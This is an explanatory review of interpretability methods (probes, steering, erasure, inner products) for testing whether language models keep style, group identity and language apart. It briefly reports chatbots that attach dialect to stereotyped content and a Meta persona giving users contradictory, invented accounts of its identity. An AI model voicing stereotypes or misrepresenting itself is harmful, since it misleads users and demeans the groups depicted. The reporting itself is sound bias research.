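# Can style be separated from identity and language in model representations?

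## What would it mean for style, identity and language to be separate inside a model?

A large language model learns to predict text from human writing. In that writing, a style, the people who favour it and the language they write in tend to occur together, so a model could predict well without representing them separately. Whether models do separate them is a question in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. The question also matters in practice, because anyone who adjusts a model's tone assumes that tone can be adjusted by itself.

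Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a more casual tone. The reply uses contractions and shorter sentences, as requested, but it also adopts the grammar of African American English and, a paragraph later, mentions basketball. These additions suggest a particular group of people, which the user didn't ask for.

That example is invented, but documented cases come close. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to speak as African American interviewees telling their life stories. The stories often featured single-parent homes, gangs, and sport or the army as a way out. When the same models wrote tweets in the dialect on everyday topics, these themes were mostly absent. Both prompts named the dialect or the group, so the result shows identity affecting content, which is not quite the same as tone affecting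 identity. Sarah Dreher's *ChatGPT Is Reinforcing Your Language Stereotypes* (2024), in Anthropology News, describes a milder case. Dreher asked ChatGPT for the meaning of life, once in a general American accent and once in a Southern one. The Southern reply used "darlin'" and "reckon", but it also dropped the pursuit of knowledge and spiritual growth and added treating people right.

Meta ran a character called Liv on its platforms, with the profile of a Black mother of two. NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025) covers a conversation with the columnist Karen Attiah in which Liv's replies combined slang, a claimed Black identity and a family recipe for fried chicken. According to Attiah's column in The Washington Post, *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025), Liv's replies to another journalist separated the dialect from that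 identity, claiming an Italian American upbringing and attributing the African American English to Liv's wife. A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence about its own workings, so these conversations don't show what the model had stored.

### Where the attributes overlap in human language

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines content as what someone conveys and style as how they convey it. Its example of a style shift is changing "Please, let us know of your needs" to "What do you want?" A register is a style tied to a social situation, such as formal or casual speech, and speakers choose it more or less deliberately. Writers also unintentionally leave traces of their age, gender, education or ethnicity. These traces point to demographic identity, which is the group a writer belongs to or the group a reader or model assigns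 them to.

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary, associated with a region or a social group. African American English matters most in this literature. In "He be doing too much", the bare "be" marks a habit, so the sentence is closer in meaning to "He is always doing too much" than to "He is doing too much". Changing the dialect of a sentence can therefore change its meaning as well as its style. *Finding A Voice* (2025) cites an estimate that 80% of African Americans speak the dialect and notes that some of its speakers are not African American, so speaking the dialect is not the same as belonging to the group.

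Culture is wider than any of these. It covers the practices and assumptions through which a group makes sense of the world, roughly the notion that *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) takes from sociolinguistics. Language identity is narrower: which language a text is in, as the model represents it. A persona, finally, is the character a model takes on in its replies, including the default helpful assistant. (Troiano and colleagues use the same word for a human author's stable traits.)

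*Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) explains the linguistic term socioindexicality, as it applies to speech, as the signalling of social identity and group affiliation through features of communication. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) points to earlier work that found such markers in writing, including social media posts, reviews and emails. The same style can mean different things in different settings. *Culture is Not Trivia* describes Asian American high schoolers who use a "foreign speaker" style to accommodate immigrant parents at home and to mock a classmate at school. A model that stored one constant meaning for that style would get one of the two situations wrong.

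Some overlaps between style and language come from grammar. A Japanese speaker saying "eat" has to choose between plain *taberu* and polite *tabemasu*, and Korean verb endings force a similar choice. Politeness can't be removed from such a sentence because the verb has no neutral form. Complete separation is therefore probably too strict a standard to apply to every pair of attributes. A model that represented Korean well would have to tie some of its representation of register to Korean grammar.

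### How an attribute becomes a direction

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, often more than a thousand numbers long in current models. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from that list and the lists of other tokens, and adds the result to that list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and its state at one token and one layer is an activation. In "They fished from the bank", the list for "bank" starts out the same as it would in a sentence about money, and the layers add the information that this bank is beside a river. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

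A list of numbers is also a point in space, with one dimension per entry. The linear representation hypothesis holds that attributes of a text correspond to directions in that space. Its best-known illustration comes from older word models, in which subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gives about the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the general idea as a sum:

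h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept. For a teenager's casual message in Spanish, the sum would contain a vector for casual, one for Spanish, one for teenager, and many for its topic.

The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about everything a model represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some attributes are directions has plenty of support but is hard to refute. Finding a direction for one attribute in one model is little evidence that the same will work for another attribute or another model. Most tools in this field still use the weaker claim as a working assumption.

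The simplest way to find a direction is to take the average activations on texts with an attribute and subtract the average on texts without it, which gives a difference-of-means vector. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did this with 7,000 tweets in African American English, each paired with a machine translation into Standard American English. The resulting vector points from the standard version towards the dialect.

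A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe for formality might give positive totals for business letters and negative ones for text messages. A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the label it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" versus "your" stones reached 99%. A probe for "formal" or "African American" might likewise fail only because the label doesn't match what the model has stored.

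Steering changes an activation h while the model runs. In its basic form, it replaces h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Adding a casual-minus-formal vector at every token should make the reply more casual. Erasure removes whatever lets a probe predict the attribute, in the simplest case by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. After formality is successfully erased, a probe for it would do no better than guessing.

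Unlike these tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not start from an attribute that the researcher has named. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and only afterwards look at what the features respond to. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge. The dictionary is large because of the superposition hypothesis, under which models hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. However, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that SAEs often do worse than simpler linear methods.

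### Four senses of "separate"

With these tools one can state what separation would amount to. There are four candidates, and each calls for a different kind of experiment.

1. Each attribute can be read. A probe recovers the style of a text from the activations, and another recovers the writer's group or the language.
2. The attributes have distinct directions, ideally at right angles. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for a right angle.
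3. One attribute can be erased while the other stays readable.
4. One attribute can be steered without moving the other.

Success on the first does not guarantee success on the second, as a simple drawing shows. An arrow of length 1, labelled "casual", points right from the centre of a sheet of paper. A second arrow of length 1, labelled "young", starts at the same point and ends 0.8 across and 0.6 up. Formal and old are the same arrows reversed. The cosine similarity of the two labelled arrows is 0.8, so they are far from perpendicular. Four texts are then placed on the sheet, each at the sum of its two arrows.

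| Text | Position (x, y) | Age score: y | Tone score: x − 4y/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| casual, young | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1 |
| casual, old | (0.2, −0.6) | −0.6 | 1 |
| formal, young | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 | −1 |
| formal, old | (−1.8, −0.6) | −0.6 | −1 |

Both scores are linear probes, and both are always correct. The tone probe subtracts just enough of y to cancel the effect of the writer's age. So linear probes can read two properties perfectly even when the properties' directions overlap heavily.

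Erasure also works on this sheet. Flattening the drawing onto its vertical axis removes tone completely and leaves age readable, but it shortens the "young" arrow to 0.6 of its original length. If the cosine similarity had been 0.99, only 0.14 would have remained, and the noise in real activations could easily hide an arrow that short.

On steering, Braun (2025) states in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that two features can change independently only if their directions are at right angles. This is true if we measure youth by how far a point extends along the "young" arrow, because a step of 1 to the right then adds 0.8 of youth. If we use the age score in the table instead, the same step adds nothing. Which measure matters for steering depends on how the model's later layers use the activation, which cannot be determined from the angle alone.

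The step to the right also requires the exact "casual" arrow. Suppose 80% of the casual samples come from young writers and 80% of the formal ones from old writers. The difference between the casual and formal means then contains the change in tone plus 60% of the full change from old to young. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that other factors that co-occur in the data may contaminate a direction recovered from contrasting examples.

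Adding attributes makes interference harder to avoid. On a flat sheet, any third arrow is a mixture of the first two, so a step along it must change the tone score, the age score or both. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar case to argue that some interference is unavoidable whenever a model has more independent concepts than dimensions. Approximate right angles, however, are common in high-dimensional spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Lee and colleagues describe how this observation weakened earlier claims that right angles reveal a meaningful separation of concepts. A low cosine similarity between a style direction and an identity direction is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the two are meaningfully separate.

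Separation in the second sense doesn't guarantee separation in the fourth. A steering vector enters at one layer, and later layers can turn a change in one attribute into a change in another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three models and found that the cosine similarity of two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one behaviour moved another. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Cosine similarity could not have predicted both effects, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that putting all its personality directions at right angles made steering substantially less effective, so forcing directions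 apart is not an easy fix either.

The fourth sense matters most to anyone who sets a model's tone, and everyday prompting already gives some reason to doubt that the separation holds in this sense. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instructed eight models to be friendly in daily conversation, and replies from six of them came across as less professional. The experiment changed the instructions and looked only at the output, so it does not show where inside the model friendliness and professionalism are linked. A somewhat less professional chatbot is tolerable, but it would be more serious if a "casual" setting moved the persona towards a stereotype of some group, or if a "professional" setting rewrote a user's dialect into the standard.

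Not every use needs that much. A developer who wants a warning when a persona drifts into a dialect needs only a reliable probe. A hospital that wants its model to ignore a patient's background but still detect urgency in a message needs separation in the third sense, which a model may have even if nobody can steer its tone cleanly.

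## How can separation be tested, and what can mislead each test?

Every test of separation starts with labelled text, and in most collections the labels are correlated, as in the earlier example of casual texts that came mostly from young writers. A researcher may then mistake a correlation in the sample for entanglement in the model. Researchers can just as easily find separation that isn't there, because some common tests indicate it almost regardless of what the model has stored.

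### Probes and control tasks

The simplest design trains one probe for style and another for group, and checks that both are accurate. This tests only whether the attributes can be read from the representation. High accuracy can mislead even about that, because a flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task just from which word it is given.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising labels. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in all sentences, so "dog" might always belong to category 12. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy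 on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The ranking of ELMo's layers also depended on the measure. With the linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

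*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these random labels don't resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but it has the same label everywhere in the control task, so the best possible model for the task only memorises each word's label. Passing the control rules out memorising words as the explanation for a probe's success, but the probe may still rely on other shortcuts.

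A probe trained to detect style could score well by detecting the writer's group instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does not study style, but one of its controls could be adapted to address this problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the activations and success. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. For formality, a researcher would shuffle the labels "formal" and "informal" among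 texts from the same group. Only accuracy above that control would be evidence that the probe detects formality.

A probe's weights are also a poor guide to how the model stores the attribute. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it, and the two can differ greatly. In the earlier drawing, the cosine similarity is 0.8 between the "casual" and "young" arrows but −0.8 between the weights of their perfect probes, so comparing the probes would give the wrong sign for the overlap.

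### Matched pairs and the angle between directions

A matched pair is two texts that ideally differ in only one attribute, such as a sentence with a slang word and the same sentence with its plain equivalent, or a sentence and its translation. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels whatever the two share. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives a direction for the attribute, and the angle between two attributes' directions tests whether they are distinct.

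Paired texts can mislead because they rarely differ in only one attribute. Someone translating English into Japanese has to choose a level of politeness that the original left open. Researchers have also paired human-written tweets in African American English with machine translations, so the resulting vector may partly point from machine text to human text. Adding more pairs won't help, because averaging removes accidental differences but keeps systematic ones. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which compares 28 language contrasts, therefore calls translated word pairs a practical proxy for ideal interventions.

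Even with perfect pairs, the angle depends on how one measures it. A popular alternative to ordinary cosine similarity is the causal inner product, which builds on a definition that *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) sets out. Two concepts are causally separable if an output exists for every combination of their values. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four places. Language and verb politeness don't, because English has no polite form of "eat" to match *tabemasu*. A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. In practice, researchers compute it as

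⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y

where C is the covariance matrix of the model's output-token vectors. A model has one such vector for each token in its vocabulary and compares the final activation with all of them to get the next token's probabilities. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which these vectors vary a lot and stretches the others. The same result comes from first "whitening" the space, which means rescaling it until the token vectors vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products.

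A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of inner product can matter. Suppose the token vectors have variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no covariance, and take x = (3, 1) and y = (3, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, but their causal inner product is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, which means they are at right angles under that measure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If a stretched copy of the space counts as the same representation, the angle between two vectors has no fixed value.

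Whitening also makes right angles even less informative than they already are in high-dimensional spaces. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal, and that the definition of a causal inner product even allows one that is zero for every pair of different vectors. A value near zero therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the values that the same procedure gives for randomly paired words. Marinov and colleagues accept the point about whitening and base their argument on which language pairs deviate from a right angle. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory behind the causal inner product covers only the last layer, while researchers often steer in the middle of the model.

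### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every style appears with every group and every language. To see why this helps, suppose a model separates informality from membership of some group perfectly, storing them along directions s and g, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An informal text adds s to the activation, a text by a writer from the group adds g, and everything else averages out.

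A researcher who doesn't know this collects 1,000 informal and 1,000 formal texts. The group wrote 90% of the informal ones and 20% of the formal ones.

| | From the group | From others | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 900 | 100 | s + 0.9g |
| Formal | 200 | 800 | 0.2g |

The difference-of-means vector for informality is

v = (s + 0.9g) − 0.2g = s + 0.7g

The vector v has length √(1 + 0.49) ≈ 1.22, so its cosine similarity is 1/1.22 ≈ 0.82 with s and 0.7/1.22 ≈ 0.57 with g. Although the model represents style and group separately, v mixes them, so adding it to an activation makes the text fully informal and also moves it 70% of the way towards the group.

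The problem is worse if the researcher also estimates a group vector from the same texts. Informal texts make up 900 of the group's 1,100 texts (82%) and 100 of the others' 900 (11%), so that vector is g + 0.71s. Its cosine similarity with v is 0.94, even though g and s are at right angles.

The same problem affects probes. A rule that assigns every informal text to the group and every formal text to others is right for 900 + 800 of the 2,000 texts, or 85%. A group probe with 85% accuracy may therefore be detecting only informality.

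Suppose the researcher instead balances the data by collecting 500 texts for each of the four combinations. The averages become s + 0.5g and 0.5g, so the difference vector is exactly s, which has a cosine similarity of 0 to g. A probe can no longer use informality to guess the group, because that rule is right for only 1,000 of the 2,000 texts, or 50%, which is chance.

If the researcher can't get more texts, they can subtract within each group and then average the differences. Inside the group the difference is (s + g) − g = s, and outside it is s − 0 = s. This estimate is noisier because one of the four averages uses only 100 texts, and it can't be computed if any combination has no texts.

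Balancing the groups controls only for labelled attributes. If the formal texts are mostly about work and the informal ones about sport, v will contain topic however carefully the groups are balanced on the labelled attributes. Researchers may also use another language model to generate text for a rare combination of attributes, which makes that model's writing patterns part of the contrast.

The calculation also assumed that informality adds the same vector for everyone. In real data one can check this by comparing the step from formal to informal inside the group with the step outside it:

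Δ = (informal, group − formal, group) − (informal, others − formal, others)

Each term is an average activation. If the attributes combine additively, Δ is zero apart from noise. A large Δ means the model represents informality differently for the two groups, and averaging over balanced texts would hide this difference.

### Transfer to a new group or language

A transfer test applies a style probe trained on one group or language to another. A formality probe trained only on English can't have learned anything specific to Korean grammar, so if it works on Korean, the two languages share some signal of formality that the probe can detect. That signal may be shallow, such as exclamation marks or sentence length, which carry over between many languages. A probe trained on simple counts of these features would show how much of the transfer they explain.

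Passing the transfer test doesn't establish that style and group have distinct directions either. The contaminated vector v = s + 0.7g scores informal texts 1 and formal texts 0 outside the group, and 1.7 and 0.7 within it. A single cut-off at 0.85 sorts all four correctly. The vector passes perfectly despite a cosine similarity of 0.57 with the group direction, because its unwanted component is constant within each group.

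A probe's failure to transfer to a new dialect can also mislead. Suppose a dialect shifts every activation by 1.5 along the informality direction. Formal and informal texts that scored 0 and 1 in the standard variety now score 1.5 and 2.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 classifies all of them as informal. Accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced test set, although the probe still ranks every informal text above every formal one. Reporting the ranking alongside the accuracy shows whether the attribute was lost or only shifted. The shift is still a form of entanglement, and a tone monitor that used this probe would flag every speaker of the dialect as informal.

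A stricter transfer test leaves one combination out of the training data. Suppose the probe is trained on the drawing with cosine similarity 0.8, without the formal texts by young writers. The line that separates the remaining casual and formal texts with the widest margin is vertical, at x = −0.8. The missing texts lie at x = −0.2, on the casual side, so the probe misclassifies all of them. When the two arrows are at right angles, the same procedure classifies them correctly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives a similar general result for image models, that generalising to unseen combinations requires concepts that add up and whose steps are at right angles. This test therefore tests directions as well as readability, although the outcome depends on how one fits the probe.

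### Erasure

An erasure experiment removes one attribute and checks whether the other stays readable. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe for the unwanted attribute. Call its weights w.
2. Multiply every activation by P = I − wwᵀ/|w|², where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w, so the probe's score becomes the same for every text.
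3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until accuracy is at chance.

The repetition is necessary because many directions may each predict the attribute a little. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier told masculine-leaning from feminine-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The method had removed the linear trace of gender and left most of the rest. (Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, turn the method around and use the removed directions to control a persona.)

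Each round also deletes a dimension that other attributes may need. *LEACE* (2023) shows that most of this damage is avoidable. Its central theorem holds that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. (The theorem covers convex losses, which include the usual ways of training a probe.) For two classes, it is therefore enough to remove one well-chosen dimension. The method, also called LEACE, does this with a formula instead of repeated training:

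r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation, W whitens the activations, Q projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Among all linear erasers that succeed, this one changes the activations least on average. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single projection along the difference of means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbourhoods of other words less.

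The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. On the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions to erase grammatical categories and still left them readable above chance, while LEACE removed 17. The INLP results suggested that the model relied on these categories most at layer 6, while the LEACE results suggested layer 11. Because almost any deletion harms a model a little, the experiments included a control that erased the same number of random dimensions. In LLaMA 7B, random erasure at every layer left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while LEACE raised it to 1.73 and an older, cruder method raised it to 3.24. Using only the cruder method would have exaggerated how much the model depends on grammatical categories.

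None of this solves the problem of correlated labels. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on tweets in African American English and Standard American English, varying the share of happy tweets that were in African American English. They then erased dialect information from the representations. The gap below is the difference between the dialects in how often the classifier recognises a given sentiment.

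| African American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Erasing dialect barely changed accuracy on balanced tweets but lowered it by 17 points at 80%. Part of that drop came from losing a shortcut, since the classifier could use the correlation between dialect and sentiment before erasure. But the remaining accuracy of 0.67 is also well below the 0.75 in the balanced case, so erasure probably removed some information about sentiment too. A researcher who saw only the last row could easily conclude that the model ties sentiment to dialect.

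Correlated labels can also make an erasure look complete when it isn't. In the 2,000 unbalanced texts, LEACE erases the group by removing the direction g + 0.71s. This leaves one number per text, t = informality − 0.71 × group, where each attribute is 1 or 0. The average of t is 0.11 both for the group and for others, so an ordinary linear probe for the group does no better than chance. But among the formal texts, t is −0.71 for every writer in the group and 0 for everyone else, so a probe trained only on those texts always identifies their writers' group correctly.

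He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. They split the covariance between activations and the group into two parts:

Cov(h, group) = average covariance within each style + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of informal texts, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the group's shares of informal and formal texts, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two styles. Erasure sets the left side to zero. If the average activations still differ and the group uses one style more than the other, the last term isn't zero, so the covariance within styles can't be zero either. When group and style are correlated, a linear eraser must therefore either leave the group readable within some style or remove the difference between the styles' average activations.

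He and colleagues tested this on images and found that traces survived within classes in all the models they examined, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data. Their remedy is to erase within each class separately. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea after noting that gender can be undetectable across a whole collection of biographies but still detectable among those of nurses.

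Recent work also tries to remove the traces that nonlinear probes can find. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that compresses an activation x into a code z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z and the label c. The training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c

If the reconstruction of the text x is perfect and the representation z is fully independent of the label c, then z contains everything about x except the label. This guarantee assumes that the label is independent of everything else in the text, which is false in most natural corpora because style and group are correlated. In a simulation, small violations of the assumption did little harm. When the correlation is strong, part of the style is evidence about the group, so no method can keep all of the style and remove all information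 about the group.

### Steering and its side effects

The most direct test of separation is to steer along a style vector and score the output for both style and the other attribute. A change in the other attribute may again come from the vector rather than the model. In the calculation above, steering with s + 0.7g would shift the group even in a model where steering with s alone would not. A side effect is evidence of entanglement in the model only if it persists with a vector computed from balanced texts.

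Researchers usually score outputs with a classifier or another language model, and these scorers can also be wrong. If a formality classifier rates African American English as informal whatever its register, it will record a change of tone when only the dialect has changed. Testing the classifier on formal and informal human-written texts in each dialect would reveal this. The strength of steering can also mislead. A vector applied too weakly appears to have no side effects because it barely changes the output, while one applied very strongly makes the text incoherent and changes every score. Two vectors are comparable only at strengths that change the intended attribute equally.

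Suppose a style vector passes all of this and changes tone cleanly. It is tempting to call it the model's representation of tone. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't follow. For small strengths α, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If some vector n has no effect on the outputs, so that Jn = 0, then

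J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of n would do, so infinitely many vectors share the same behaviour.

Comparing the angles between steering vectors can mislead, because the vectors can contain components that don't affect the model's output. Suppose s, g and n are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and adding n has no effect on the output. Then s + 2n and g + 2n steer exactly like s and g, but their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 instead of 0. Nobody could tell from the outputs which pair the model uses.

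Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two models and five traits, including formality and politeness. For each trait, they made one vector from the difference of means and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the trait scores of the resulting texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. For formality, the cosine similarities were 0.14 and 0.20. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the original vector also changed the trait scores very little.

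These experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. For sentiment in one model, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but gave similar scores, which would also happen if neither vector had much effect. A more direct comparison measured changes in the next-token scores. In the smaller model, steering for formality moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. The perpendicular vector therefore had a substantial effect on the model's output, even though it barely changed the formality classifier's score.

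The paper emphasizes that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved these scores even more. But two random vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if every direction mattered equally. The smaller model's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. The larger model's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which modestly supports the claim.

The experiments show that quite different vectors can produce similar trait scores, so the fact that a vector works doesn't establish that it is how the model stores tone. The case would be stronger if the same direction also tracked tone in ordinary text, and if removing it weakened the model's tone when nobody had steered it.

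### A checklist for disentanglement claims

These questions apply equally to claims that two attributes are separate and to claims that they are entangled.

1. Does the experiment test the kind of separation that the claim is about? Two accurate probes don't support a claim about steering.
2. How many texts were there for each combination of style, group and language? If they were unbalanced, how well does one label predict the other without any model?
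3. Did the probes beat a control with labels shuffled within groups, and a baseline that sees only surface features such as length and punctuation?
4. In a matched pair, what else changed? Machine translation and level of politeness are common culprits.
5. Which inner product and which layer do the angles come from, and what angles do random pairs give under the same procedure?
6. After erasure, did anyone look for the attribute within each style separately and with a nonlinear probe? Did the attribute that was supposed to survive do better than it does after damage of similar size to the wanted information, and did random erasure of the same number of dimensions leave the model intact?
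7. Were the side effects of steering measured at equal strength on the intended attribute, by a classifier that can itself tell the two attributes apart?
8. Does the conclusion survive another way of extracting the vector, another dataset and another model?

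## Is language identity a separate direction?

Language is the easiest of these attributes to study because people rarely disagree about whether a text is in French, and translations provide many matched pairs. If a model didn't represent even language separately from other attributes, it would be surprising if it represented tone or a writer's background separately.

### Reading the language layer by layer

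Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of six models to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese apart. Each probe received only the activation at a sentence's last token. At the embedding layer, which only looks up a starting vector for each token, average accuracy was close to the 20% expected by chance. After the first layer, it was between 93% and 99.8%, depending on the model. Nonlinear probes were only about 0.6 percentage points more accurate on average.

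In the paper's table, linear probes averaged 85.5% accuracy on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although the paper describes accuracy as above 90% in every model. Nonlinear probes averaged 4.5 points higher on GPT-OSS-20B, and at the last layer the linear probe recognised only 59% of the Chinese sentences. In the other five models, nonlinear probes had no advantage on average.

The jump at the first layer is less remarkable than it looks because the last token of a sentence is often a full stop. A full stop starts with the same representation whatever text comes before it, so the probe may only be detecting information that the first layer copied there from the other tokens.

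An older view holds that language identity fades in a model's middle layers. Part of the evidence comes from converting a middle layer's activation directly into next-token probabilities, as if it were the last layer's. In an example from *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025), a prompt calls for the Japanese word for "hot", and models trained mostly on English often favour the English word in the middle layers and the Japanese one only later. The effect varies by model, and *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) found English a stronger competitor in Llama 2 than in the more multilingual Aya 23 and Apertus. Other evidence comes from transplanting activations between prompts, which can separate a concept from the language that expresses it, according to the review in *LangFIR* (2026).

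Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenge this view using Llama 3.2 1B. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and computed the average activation for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A classifier for about 200 languages scored 0.91 out of 1 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

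These results establish that language is readable at every depth. Martins and Dunn also conclude that language organises the activations more than content does, but the comparison with averages can't show this. Averaging hundreds of thousands of sentences removes almost everything about any one sentence's meaning, so the three averages differ in little except language. A sentence's activation can therefore be closest to the average for its own language even if language makes up only a small part of that activation.

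### How shared meaning and a language label coexist

Suppose an activation is the sum of a meaning vector m, which translations share, and a language vector l. Suppose also that m is at right angles to every language vector, and that the language vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation is then

|m|² / (|m|² + |l|²)

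If l is 0.29 times as long as m, the similarity is 0.92. The two activations point in almost the same direction, but a linear probe can still identify the language perfectly because it can measure l and ignore m.

Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model. The average similarity between translations was 0.92 in the middle layer, against 0.59 in the first and 0.38 in the last. On one multilingual dataset, a linear probe's score for identifying the language was 94 out of 100 in the first layer and still 92 in the middle. A classifier that gives each sentence the language of its nearest neighbours dropped from 84 to 55. It uses the whole activation, so shared meaning can outweigh shared language. (A high similarity between translations is evidence of shared meaning only if unrelated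 sentences are less similar, because activations often have a large component in common whatever the text.)

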